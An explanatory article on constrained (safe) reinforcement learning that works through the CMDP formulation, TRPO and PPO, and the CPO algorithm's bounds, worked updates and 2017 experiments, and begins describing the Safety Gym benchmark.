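# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks and the baselines CPO and P3O

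## The constrained reinforcement learning problem and its terms

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent to earn reward while keeping a separately measured cost, such as collisions, under a set limit. The agent is usually a simulated robot or vehicle. Researchers compare training methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks and scoring rules. Two methods that often appear in these comparisons are Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, and Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), from 2022. Both build on ordinary reinforcement learning, a formal model called the constrained Markov decision process, and two older algorithms, TRPO and PPO, which limit how much an agent's behaviour changes in each round of learning.

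### States, actions and returns

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes a state s (for a wheeled robot, its speed and the distances to nearby objects) and takes an action a (such as turning or accelerating). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward r. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters.

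Learning by trial and error can be dangerous outside a simulator. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the benchmark of that name, describes a factory robot arm that may move at random when training starts and hit someone working nearby.

The agent's aim is a high total of reward, the return. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that the expected discounted return of a policy is

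J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E denotes the average over all the chance in the policy and the environment. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the policy. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, minus V(s). For example, if a robot's expected return at a junction is 5, and its expected return from turning left is 7, then turning left has an advantage of 2. The learning algorithm makes actions with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable.

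### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the same sequential decision problem with a second number at each step, the cost c, and a limit d that the designer chooses. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected cost return J_C(π) just as they define J(π), with costs in place of rewards. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

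A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. Cost has its own value and advantage functions. An action with a positive cost advantage has a higher expected cost than the policy's average behaviour in that state. In benchmarks, the cost is often 1 for an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise.

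A policy gets no credit for reducing its cost further below the limit d. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer.

### Why not subtract a penalty?

OpenAI's announcement illustrates the difference between a constraint and a fixed penalty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it. If the designer instead combines everything into one reward and fixes the fine in advance, reckless driving is profitable when the pay per trip is high enough. Ray and colleagues add that designers can't compute the right penalty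 for a desired level of safety without running the training, and that even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does nothing to keep the agent safe during training.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) tests how hard it is to choose penalty weights by hand. The test used a navigation task with up to three side conditions: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Each condition was tried with seven penalty weights, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times it. With the marker condition alone, every weight produced a feasible policy, and many of these policies also navigated well. With the terrain condition added, 2 of 49 training runs produced a policy that was both feasible and good at the task. With all three conditions,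 none of 343 did. These results come from one task and a coarse grid, and the paper acknowledges that an expert would not search so blindly. But each new condition multiplies the number of combinations by the number of weights tried, so the search grows even faster with a finer grid.

Constraints may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. Somebody still has to write the cost function, and if it omits a hazard, a harmful policy will count as feasible. Ray and colleagues raise this objection and reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule against striking people should carry over from one task to the next better than a reward for assembling a particular product. They offer the second point as a conjecture, and neither point removes the objection.

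The designer also has to choose the cost limit. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work that required training an unconstrained agent first to find out what range of costs was normal. The choice is easier when the cost at each step is either 1 or 0, because the average cost per step is then the fraction of time the agent spends misbehaving, and a designer can decide what fraction is acceptable.

### Two routes and the price of cost

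Suppose an agent makes the same trip again and again, by one of two routes. The short route earns 10 and costs 40. The long route earns 6 and costs 10. These are totals per trip, without discounting, and the limit is 25. Always taking the short route is infeasible. Always taking the long one is feasible but earns only 6, and leaves 15 units of permitted cost unused. Let the agent take the short route with probability p:

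expected return = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

expected cost = 10 + 30p ≤ 25

The limit allows p up to 1/2, and return rises with p, so the best policy takes each route half the time. Its average return is 8 and its average cost is exactly 25.

Now put a price λ on each unit of cost. The short route is worth 10 − 40λ and the long one 6 − 10λ, and the two are equal when 30λ = 4, that is, when λ = 4/30, or about 0.133. This price is the Lagrange multiplier of the problem. It also measures what the limit costs the agent in reward: raising d from 25 to 26 would let p rise by 1/30, which is worth 4/30 of return. The usual way to write the priced objective is the Lagrangian,

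L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

At λ = 4/30, the short route scores 10 − 2 = 8 and the long route scores 6 + 2 = 8, so every mixture of them also scores 8. The short route scores highest at any lower λ, and the long route at any higher λ, so no fixed λ makes the half-and-half policy the only optimal one.

A fixed penalty is hard to tune, and in some problems no value is right. The essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the general reason. With a single reward, at least one optimal policy never randomises, whereas every solution to a constrained problem may have to randomise. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), gives an example with three locations, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two of them and as much as possible at the one in between. Flipping a fair coin at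 every step solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of rewards for the three locations can ensure that an agent learns to do so. The 2020 essay acknowledges that randomising has a practical drawback, because the designer of an autonomous car would find it hard to account for a decision made by flipping a coin.

CPO and P3O constrain the average cost. The half-and-half policy is feasible under this constraint, but it is odd to call it safe when half of its trips cost 40, over the limit of 25. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists another form of constraint, in which the total cost must stay under the limit with at least a stated probability. If 90% of trips had to cost no more than 25, the agent could take the short route only one time in ten, and it would earn 6.4.

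In a real task nobody knows the two routes' totals beforehand, so the price has to come out of the training. A Lagrangian method raises λ while the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowers it, never below zero, while the cost is under:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. Take η = 0.01 and start from λ = 0. The agent prefers the short route, overshoots the limit by 15, and λ rises to 0.15. That is above 0.133, so the agent switches to the long route, undershoots by 15, and λ falls back to 0. The cycle repeats for ever. Averaged over time, the agent earns 8 at a cost of 25, which is the optimum, and yet at no moment does it hold the optimal policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version: under mild assumptions, an agent that keeps updating its multipliers while it acts will satisfy the constraints in the long run and come close to the best return, but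 there is no such promise for the policy that remains if one stops the updates at some point. A neural network shifts by degrees where this agent flips between routes, so the swings may be gentler. Still, anyone who halts training and keeps the last policy should check which side of the limit it fell on.

### Keeping each update small

CPO and P3O both have to predict how a change of policy will affect reward and cost before the agent tries it. The improvement of a new policy over the old one depends on the old policy's advantages, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. The agent has no data from those states yet, so *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) substitutes the states that the old policy visited. The estimate is good as long as the two policies are nearly the same.

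The usual measure of how much two policies differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of action probabilities p and q, it is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all actions, and it is zero only when they are identical. If a policy that turns left or right with equal probability changes to 60% left, the divergence is about 0.02 with the new policy as p. A change to 90% left gives 0.37. The order of the two policies matters a little. TRPO puts the old policy first, which raises 0.37 to 0.51 but barely changes 0.02, while CPO puts the new policy first. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on the 2015 theory, states that the guarantee holds in either order.

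That guarantee is a lower bound. The true return of the new policy is at least the estimate minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)² and ε is the largest advantage in absolute size. At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, and an algorithm that took the bound literally would barely move. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and solves

maximise E[(π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A(s, a)] subject to average KL ≤ δ.

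The ratio reweights actions sampled from the old policy as if the new policy had chosen them, and the policies within the KL limit δ form the trust region. The theory uses the maximum divergence over states. Replacing it with the average makes the problem solvable, but the proof no longer strictly applies. CPO adds a cost constraint to this scheme.

Solving a constrained problem at every update is laborious. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, get a similar effect with a simpler objective. Write ρ for the ratio of new to old probability. PPO maximises the average of

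min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where ε is now a small constant, typically 0.2, and clip replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 by the nearer end of it. If an action with positive advantage had probability 0.5, raising it to 0.6 improves the objective and raising it further adds nothing. For an action with negative advantage the gain stops at 0.4. When the ratio has moved in the harmful direction, the minimum keeps the whole loss in view, so the algorithm still has a reason to undo the change. Clipping removes an incentive and builds no wall: the same parameters serve many states, and an update made for the sake of one can carry the ratio past 1.2 in another.

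Clipping had a large effect in the PPO paper's test, which used seven simulated robotics tasks with three runs each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the objective averaged −0.39 without clipping or a penalty and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. Versions with a KL penalty averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. P3O keeps PPO's clipping and adds a clipped penalty for cost.

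### Safe when, and by which count?

An agent can behave dangerously for much of its training and still end with a safe policy. In some applications this is harmless. Roy and colleagues, for example, wanted video game characters that behave well, and it doesn't matter how such a character behaves during training. But a robot that trains among people could hurt them, so Achiam and colleagues aimed to make every policy during training satisfy the constraints, at least nearly.

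The two kinds of safety need separate measurements. The final policy is measured by its average cost per episode. For training, Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average cost of a training episode was exactly at the limit. Because it is an average, the cost rate can hide violations. A run with 100 episodes at a cost of 100 and then 900 at a cost of 10 has a cost rate of 0.019, which is below 0.025, although each of the first 100 episodes had four times the allowed cost. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this problem for long runs and for runs whose cost fluctuates. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final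 policy, and not safety during training.

Papers also differ on whether to discount cost. The theory of CPO uses discounted cost, whereas the Safety Gym evaluation sums the cost over an episode without discounting. If an agent hits something every tenth step of a 1,000-step episode, its undiscounted cost is 100, but its discounted cost, with γ = 0.99, is about 10. With a limit of 25, it would meet the discounted constraint but have four times the allowed undiscounted cost. Discounting also gives later collisions less weight. The discounted cost of 25 collisions is about 22 if they occur in the first 25 steps and about 0.001 if they occur in the last 25, while the undiscounted cost is 25 in both cases.

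## How Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) works and its first tests, 2017

Achiam and colleagues presented CPO at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017. Algorithms for constrained problems already existed, but they did not keep the agent safe during training. Uchibe and Doya's 2007 method could correct a policy that had reached the limit but could not prevent it from becoming unsafe. Primal-dual methods, which adjust the weight given to cost during training, guarantee a feasible policy only at the end. Achiam and colleagues wanted a method that would keep policies nearly feasible throughout training and work for neural networks.

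In principle, each CPO update searches the policies close to the current policy π_k and picks the one with the highest return J(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d. Measuring a candidate's cost directly would mean running it even if it is unsafe, so CPO predicts each candidate's cost from data that the current policy collected.

### Predicting the effect of a change

The prediction starts from an exact identity. Take one episode of a new policy π′ and score each action with the old policy's advantage. On average, the advantage of the action at step t is

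r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the state the agent started from. Now discount these scores and add them up. The term γV(s₁) appears with a plus sign at step 0 and a minus sign at step 1, so it cancels, and so does every later value. What remains is the discounted return of the episode minus V(s₀). The average of V(s₀) over starting states is the old policy's expected return, which gives

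J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …]

where the states and actions come from the new policy and the advantages from the old one. The same identity holds for cost, with J_C and the cost advantage A_C.

The right-hand side still depends on the states that the new policy would visit. Like TRPO, CPO substitutes the old policy's states, while taking the actions from the new policy. This gives a predicted change in return, L(π′), and a predicted change in cost, L_C(π′). These predictions are called surrogates because they stand in for the true changes. The agent can estimate them from data it already has.

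A small example shows what the surrogate leaves out. Once per episode, a robot reaches a door and goes through it with probability p. Behind the door is a corridor, where the robot runs with probability q. Running has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, so without discounting the expected cost is pq. The old policy has p = q = 0.1 and an expected cost of 0.01. If both probabilities rise to 0.2, the expected cost rises by 0.03 to 0.04.

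The surrogate predicts an increase of 0.02. It includes the extra entries at the old rate of running (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) and the extra running on the old number of entries (another 0.01). It omits the extra running on the extra entries, because the old policy seldom visited the corridor. The omitted term is the product of the two changes, so it matters little while both are small. If p and q jump to 0.9, the true increase is 0.80, but the surrogate predicts 0.16.

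### A bound on the error

How large can the error be? In each state it equals the difference between how often the two policies visit that state, multiplied by the new policy's average advantage there. Let ε_C be the largest such average in any state, in absolute size:

ε_C = max over s of |E[A_C(s, a)]|, with a from the new policy.

The error is then at most ε_C times the total difference in visits.

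The difference in visits depends in turn on how differently the two policies act. The derivation measures this by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. A change from 50% left to 60% left is a distance of 0.1. One different action can put the agent in different states for the rest of the episode, and this is why a factor of 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of steps that matter, enters the bound. Achiam and colleagues prove that

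J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + L_C(π′) + [2γε_C / (1 − γ)²] · E[TV]

where E[TV] is the average total variation distance over the states the old policy visits. For return, a matching lower bound holds, with the last term subtracted.

The new bound improves on TRPO's theory by using the average divergence across states instead of the largest divergence in any state. It therefore allows a policy to change sharply in one rarely visited state, because that change has little effect on the average. The bound still contains one maximum over states, in ε_C.

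To connect the bound to a trust region, the proof replaces total variation with KL divergence using Pinsker's inequality, under which the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). For the change from 50% to 60% left, the KL divergence is about 0.02, so √(KL/2) is about 0.1, which is very close to the actual total variation distance.

The theorem in the paper is more general than the version here because it allows any function of the state in place of the old policy's value function. With the new policy's value function, the error term vanishes, but recomputing that function for every candidate policy would take too much computation to be useful.

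### The update and its guarantee

One could build the error term into the update by requiring the predicted cost plus the largest possible error to stay under d, and by penalising the reward objective in the same way. In theory, every new policy would then be feasible and no worse than the last. If the first policy was feasible, a solution would always exist, because leaving the policy unchanged would satisfy the constraint. But each update would barely change the policy, as with TRPO's bound.

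CPO therefore drops the error term and uses a trust region:

maximise L(π) subject to J_C(π_k) + L_C(π) ≤ d and average KL ≤ δ.

Without the cost condition, this is TRPO. The price of dropping the error term is that the new policy may exceed the limit, and the bound gives the worst case:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε_C / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the square root is 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The permitted excess passes 100 when ε_C exceeds 100/1,400, or about 0.07, and the bound then no longer rules out any policy. This happens if, in even one state, the new policy's choices change the expected future cost by more than 0.07, which is less than a tenth of the maximum cost of a single step.

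The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the factor about 5,600. The largest possible discounted cost is then 200, so the bound no longer limits the cost once ε_C exceeds about 0.036.

A smaller trust region tightens the bound only slowly, because the excess shrinks with the square root of δ. To reduce an excess of 100 to 1, with ε_C unchanged, δ would have to fall from 0.01 to 0.000001. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis to a different kind of constraint, acknowledges that its bound also loosens as the discount factor approaches 1, unless the trust region shrinks to match.

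The excess cost that the bound permits does not add up from one update to the next, because each update starts from a new measurement of the current policy's cost and compares the predicted cost with the limit d.

CPO also guarantees that the return falls by at most √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)² in one update, where ε is the reward counterpart of ε_C. The proof relies on the agent being able to keep its old policy, for which L is zero, so the best available policy must have an L of at least zero. This argument fails if the old policy is over the cost limit, because the agent can't keep it and the best feasible policy may have a lower predicted return.

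### Turning the update into a computation

A neural network policy has thousands of parameters, so solving the update exactly would take too long. Because the trust region is small, simple approximations to the three functions are good enough inside it. Let x be the change in the parameters.

The predicted return becomes linear, gᵀx, where g is the gradient of the return (the direction in which it rises fastest, with a length equal to the rate of rise). The predicted cost also becomes linear, c + bᵀx, where b is the gradient of the cost and c = J_C(π_k) − d is the current policy's cost minus the limit. A negative c means the current policy's cost is below the limit.

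The KL divergence needs a quadratic, ½xᵀHx. At x = 0 the two policies are identical, so the divergence is zero and so is its slope, which leaves the curvature H as the first term that matters. For the policy that turns left or right with equal probability, the quadratic puts a change to 60% left at 0.02, which is correct to two decimals, and a change to 90% left at 0.32, where the true divergence is 0.37. The approximate problem is

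maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Geometrically, the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current policy, and the cost limit is a flat boundary. If the whole ellipsoid lies on the feasible side of the boundary, the limit has no effect. If the boundary cuts through the ellipsoid, only part of the trust region is feasible. If the whole ellipsoid lies on the infeasible side, no feasible update exists.

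When a solution exists, it has the form

x = (1/μ) · H⁻¹(g − λb)

where λ is the price of cost and μ is the price of moving away from the old policy. The two prices come from a second optimisation, called the dual problem, which has one unknown for the trust region and one for each cost. With a single cost there are just two unknowns, however large the network is, and the paper gives an explicit formula for them.

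The remaining obstacle is computing H⁻¹. The policy network for the largest robot in the 2017 tests has about 9,000 parameters, so H has about 81 million entries, and inverting it at every update would be impractical. CPO instead approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b without forming H⁻¹, using the conjugate gradient method. This method solves equations of the form Hy = g by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector and improving its estimate of y each time.

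### A worked update

The whole calculation can be shown in two dimensions. Let H be the identity matrix, g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0) and δ = 0.5. The trust region ½(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ 0.5 is then a disc of radius 1. Increasing either coordinate raises the return, but only x₁ affects the cost.

Suppose the current policy's cost is 0.1 under the limit, so c = −0.1. Without the limit, the best step would be (0.707, 0.707), which would take the cost about 0.61 over the limit. The cost condition requires x₁ ≤ 0.1, so the best allowed step sets x₁ = 0.1 and makes x₂ as large as the radius allows, which is √(1 − 0.01) = 0.995. This step raises the predicted return by 1.095, compared with 1.414 without the limit.

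The multipliers λ and μ follow from the solution formula. The second coordinate gives 1/μ = 0.995, and the first gives (1 − λ)/μ = 0.1, so λ is about 0.90. Loosening the limit by 0.01 would therefore raise the return by about 0.009.

With c = 1.2 the condition becomes x₁ ≤ −1.2, which lies outside the disc. CPO then uses a recovery step that ignores reward and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

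x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b.

Here that is (−1, 0). The policy remains 0.2 over the limit, and the predicted return drops by 1. If the approximations hold and the gradients stay the same, the next update starts from c = 0.2, where a feasible step exists again.

| Cost relative to limit, c | Step | Price of cost, λ | Predicted change in return | Predicted c after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | (0.707, 0.707) | 0 | +1.41 | −0.09 |
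| −0.1 | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.90 | +1.09 | 0 |
| 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.980) | 1.20 | +0.78 | 0 |
| 0.8 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 2.33 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 1.2 | (−1, 0) | none (recovery) | −1.00 | 0.2 |

At c = −0.8 the limit has no effect and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At c = 0.8 a feasible step exists but lowers the return, a case the reward guarantee does not cover. The Lagrange multiplier for the limit changes from row to row because CPO computes it from scratch at each update, whereas a Lagrangian method would adjust its previous value slightly.

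### From the theorem to the program

One round of the implemented algorithm runs as follows.

1. Run the current policy and record its states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. From these records, estimate the advantages, the gradients g and b, the curvature H and the excess c.
3. If the approximate problem has a solution, compute the prices and the proposed step. If not, propose the recovery step.
4. Test the proposed step on the recorded data, and shorten it until the estimated cost and KL conditions hold.

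The last stage is a backtracking line search, which can shorten the proposed step. It corrects for errors in the linear and quadratic approximations because it evaluates the surrogates themselves for the proposed policy. It can't correct for states that the old policy never visited, since it reuses that policy's data. Shortening the step also has a drawback when the current policy is over the limit, because half a step gives only about half of the intended reduction in cost.

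The worst-case bound applies when the CPO update is solved exactly, with exact advantages and an exact measurement of J_C, but the program only approximates all three. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that its own bounds and CPO's leave out the error from estimating advantages and expected costs from sampled episodes.

The size of that error depends on the task. In one of the 2017 tasks, a four-legged robot had to avoid bombs, with a limit of 0.2 bombs per episode. Each update used 100,000 steps of experience, or 200 full-length episodes. If hits are independent, the average number of hits over 200 episodes has a standard error of about 0.03, roughly a sixth of the limit. A policy exactly at the limit will look safe in some batches and unsafe in others.

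Errors in estimating the advantages caused problems in practice. Achiam and colleagues used generalised advantage estimation, which combines observed outcomes with the predictions of a value network. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much weight the method gives to outcomes further ahead. For the more complex robots, a setting of 1 for the cost advantages exaggerated the size of the cost gradient and led CPO to take unsafe steps, a problem that users could not have predicted from the theorem. They tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 and chose 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

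The recovery step has no guarantee either, and it can slow learning. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that CPO is most likely to find no feasible update early in training, because a randomly initialised policy may need many updates before it can satisfy the limit. During those updates, the algorithm lowers cost without learning about reward. How much this matters depends on where the robot starts. One that can't yet walk rarely leaves a safe area around it, but one that starts among hazards may hit them from the first episode.

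*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) keeps CPO's style of analysis but reshapes the trust region to contain only policies whose predicted cost is within the limit. The region grows as a weight β gets smaller. As β approaches zero, it fills the interior of CPO's feasible trust region, and the update approaches CPO's.

### Cost shaping

Achiam and colleagues expected the approximations to cause violations and added a margin of safety. In place of the true cost C, the algorithm constrains a larger cost,

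C⁺ = C + Δ

where Δ is never negative. In their experiments C was 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and Δ was the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. A small neural network, which the program updated in every round, predicted this probability. If the network puts the chance of crossing into an unsafe area at 30%, the agent pays 0.3 at once, before anything has gone wrong.

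The shaped cost is never below the true cost, so a policy whose shaped cost is within the limit also satisfies the original constraint. Shaping also gives the learning algorithm more information. When unsafe states are rare, most steps have a true cost of 0, but the shaped cost still distinguishes steps that lead towards danger from those that don't.

The weight on the predicted risk, Δ, has to suit the task. It was 1 in most tasks but 0.01 in the bomb-avoiding task with the four-legged robot. At a weight of 1, a predicted risk of only 1% at each of 500 steps would have added 5 to the undiscounted cost of an episode, when the limit was 0.2.

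### The Circle and Gather tasks

The 2017 experiments used two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for moving fast around a circle and staying close to it. The circle had a radius of 15 for the simplest robot and 10 for the others, but the safe area was a strip extending only 2.5 or 3 to either side of the centre. Each step outside the strip incurs a cost of 1. There are no walls, so the agent can detect the strip's edges only through the cost. The best path that satisfies the constraint replaces the circle with straight segments.

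In Gather, the agent receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. There were two apples and eight bombs for the simplest robot, and eight of each for the four-legged robot. The four-legged robot also lost 10 points of reward if it fell over, which ended the episode.

The tests used three simulated robots: a point mass with 2 action values, a four-legged "ant" with 8, and a simple humanoid with 10. The ant observed 32 numbers at each step and the humanoid 102. Achiam and colleagues trained every combination of robot and task except the humanoid in Gather.

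| Task | Steps per episode | Steps of experience per update | Cost limit | Seeds | Steps ahead for Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 5 | no shaping |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 |

The limits allow very different amounts of unsafe behaviour. A feasible policy may touch about one bomb every ten episodes in Point-Gather, but may spend several steps of every episode outside the strip in the Circle tasks. Achiam, Held and colleagues released their code for the robotics toolkit rllab, with a script that runs CPO on Point-Gather.

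### The fixed-penalty test

One experiment compared CPO with TRPO trained on the reward minus the shaped cost times a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50. The 2017 paper prints this formula with a plus sign, which would have rewarded unsafe behaviour. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gives it with a minus sign.

In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 was too weak, and the ant pursued reward while accumulating very high costs. A penalty of 5 was too strong, and the ant kept its cost low but never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a workable balance without a hand-chosen penalty. The agent in the two-route example was similarly sensitive to the penalty, where a small change around 0.133 reversed its choice.

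The authors tried no fixed penalties between 1 and 5 in Ant-Circle, so a value in that range might have worked. But the useful range is narrow, less than a factor of five wide.

### The comparison with PDO and TRPO

Achiam and colleagues built a harder test for CPO, a method called primal-dual optimisation (PDO) that also adjusts its penalty automatically. PDO is a Lagrangian method that starts from λ = 0 and updates the multiplier λ by the usual rule, with step size η. To make the comparison fair, they gave it the same trust region, line search and training settings as CPO. The one important difference is the value of λ. PDO always moves in the direction H⁻¹(g − λb), using whatever λ the update rule has reached.

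In the two-dimensional example with c = −0.1, PDO starts with a Lagrange multiplier of 0 and takes the step (0.707, 0.707), which puts its cost about 0.61 over the limit. With η = 0.01, the multiplier then rises by about 0.006, whereas CPO would have set it to 0.90 before taking the step. If the excess stayed at 0.61, PDO would need about 150 updates to reach 0.90. Costs in the real tasks were much larger, so the multiplier changed faster there, but still only after a violation.

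In Ant-Circle, PDO stayed approximately within the limit for roughly the first 350 updates because the ant had not yet learned to run. Once it could run, it left the safe strip, and the cost rose sharply before PDO had raised the penalty enough to stop it. PDO usually ended with a feasible policy, but it did not stay feasible throughout training.

In the two point-mass tasks, Achiam and colleagues also started PDO with a high penalty multiplier, λ = 1,000. PDO then satisfied the constraint, but its return could be substantially lower. They argued that a high initial λ would not be enough in general, because λ can fall while the agent is safe and then be too low when the agent learns a new, more dangerous skill.

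TRPO, which ignored cost, exceeded the limit in all the tasks. This check was necessary because the tasks could not have tested the effect of constraints if the best unconstrained behaviour had already been safe.

CPO approximately enforced the limit in all five tasks, and in the two point-mass tasks its cost followed the limit almost exactly. The authors found that CPO generally controlled cost better than PDO did, without giving up return.

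In four of the five tasks, though, the cost curves in this comparison show the shaped cost; only Point-Gather had no shaping. When the shaped cost is at the limit, the true cost is lower, so the curves understate how safe the policies were. A shaped cost slightly above the limit does not necessarily mean that the agent broke the original constraint. The curves still allow a fair comparison of CPO with PDO, because they show how well each algorithm controlled the cost it was meant to control.

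A separate experiment measured the true cost in Ant-Circle and Ant-Gather, with and without shaping. Shaping almost eliminated the violations caused by CPO's approximations, and CPO stayed nearly within the limit even without it. These results are better evidence for the algorithm than the worst-case bound, which allows far larger violations, but they come from one robot in two tasks.

The evidence against PDO was weaker than the evidence for CPO. PDO's results depend heavily on η, the step size for updating its penalty weight. A small η makes the penalty react too late, while a large one makes it overcorrect, leaving the agent too cautious. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.01 and reported the better result, from 0.01. They cited the lack of such a setting as an advantage of CPO, but CPO also required a search for its cost-advantage setting. Each comparison used averages over 5 or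 10 seeds in tasks they had designed themselves.

In his thesis, Achiam kept the 2017 results but qualified the paper's conclusion that CPO generally outperformed PDO. He added "in these experiments" and described the story as "complicated". By then, he and his colleagues had found CPO's limits by testing it on Safety Gym, a broader benchmark.

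## Safety Gym and the first common test of CPO, 2019

All the 2017 evidence for CPO came from tasks its inventors had built. Other research groups used their own tasks and counted violations in their own ways, which made results hard to compare. In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym as a shared benchmark, and Ray and colleagues published the first scores on it. One of the three authors was Achiam, the lead author of the CPO paper. Contrary to his earlier finding, simple Lagrangian methods kept roughly to the cost limit and CPO did not.

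### Robots, tasks and unsafe elements

In every Safety Gym environment, a robot has a task to do on a cluttered floor in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Point, the simplest robot, moves in a plane and has one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs and twelve joint controls. Its designers intended random actions to keep it upright and move it around a little, so that a learning algorithm has something to start from.

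The tasks are Goal, Button and Push. In Goal the robot drives to a marked circle, in Button it presses the highlighted button, and in Push it moves a box into a circle. After each success the program picks a new target, and the episode continues until step 1,000. Five kinds of object can make a task unsafe.

| Element | What it is | What incurs a cost | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | a circle on the floor that the robot can drive through | entering it | all tasks |
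| Vase | a small block that moves when hit | touching or moving it | Goal, level 2 |
| Pillar | a rigid, fixed barrier | touching it | Push, level 2 |
| Button | a possible target in the Button task | pressing the wrong one | Button |
| Gremlin | an object that moves quickly | touching it | Button |

Each pairing of robot and task comes at three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, so that researchers can check whether an algorithm learns the task at all. Level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many, so 18 of the 27 environments have a safety cost.

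Safety Gym generates a new layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot rely on memorising one safe path. Ray and colleagues thought that earlier benchmarks, such as the Atari games, demanded too little generalisation to new layouts. Safety Gym's layouts all come from the same random distribution and contain the same kinds of object, and the standard benchmark reserves none for a separate test.

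At each step, the benchmark assigns a single cost of 1 if the robot is in any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. The cost is the same whether the robot touches one vase or two, and however hard it collides.

### One episode of PointGoal1

PointGoal1 combines the Point robot, the Goal task and level 1. At the start of each episode, the program randomly places the robot, a goal, eight hazards and one vase on the floor. The vase is an obstacle, but hitting it does not add to the cost signal.

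The robot has no map, only readings of its own motion and a simulated sensor called pseudo-lidar. Real lidar finds objects by sending out beams of light, but here the program loops over the objects, works out which are in range, and fills in the readings directly. According to the documentation of Safety-Gymnasium, a later version of the suite, Goal at level 1 has three separate sensors, for the goal, the hazards and the vase. Each sensor has a range of 3 units, divides the circle around the robot into 16 segments of 22.5 degrees, and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each segment, so the policy receives 48 numbers about its surroundings. As OpenAI explains in its notes on the code, an object also adds a weak signal to the neighbouring segments, so that the readings change smoothly when it passes from one segment to the next.

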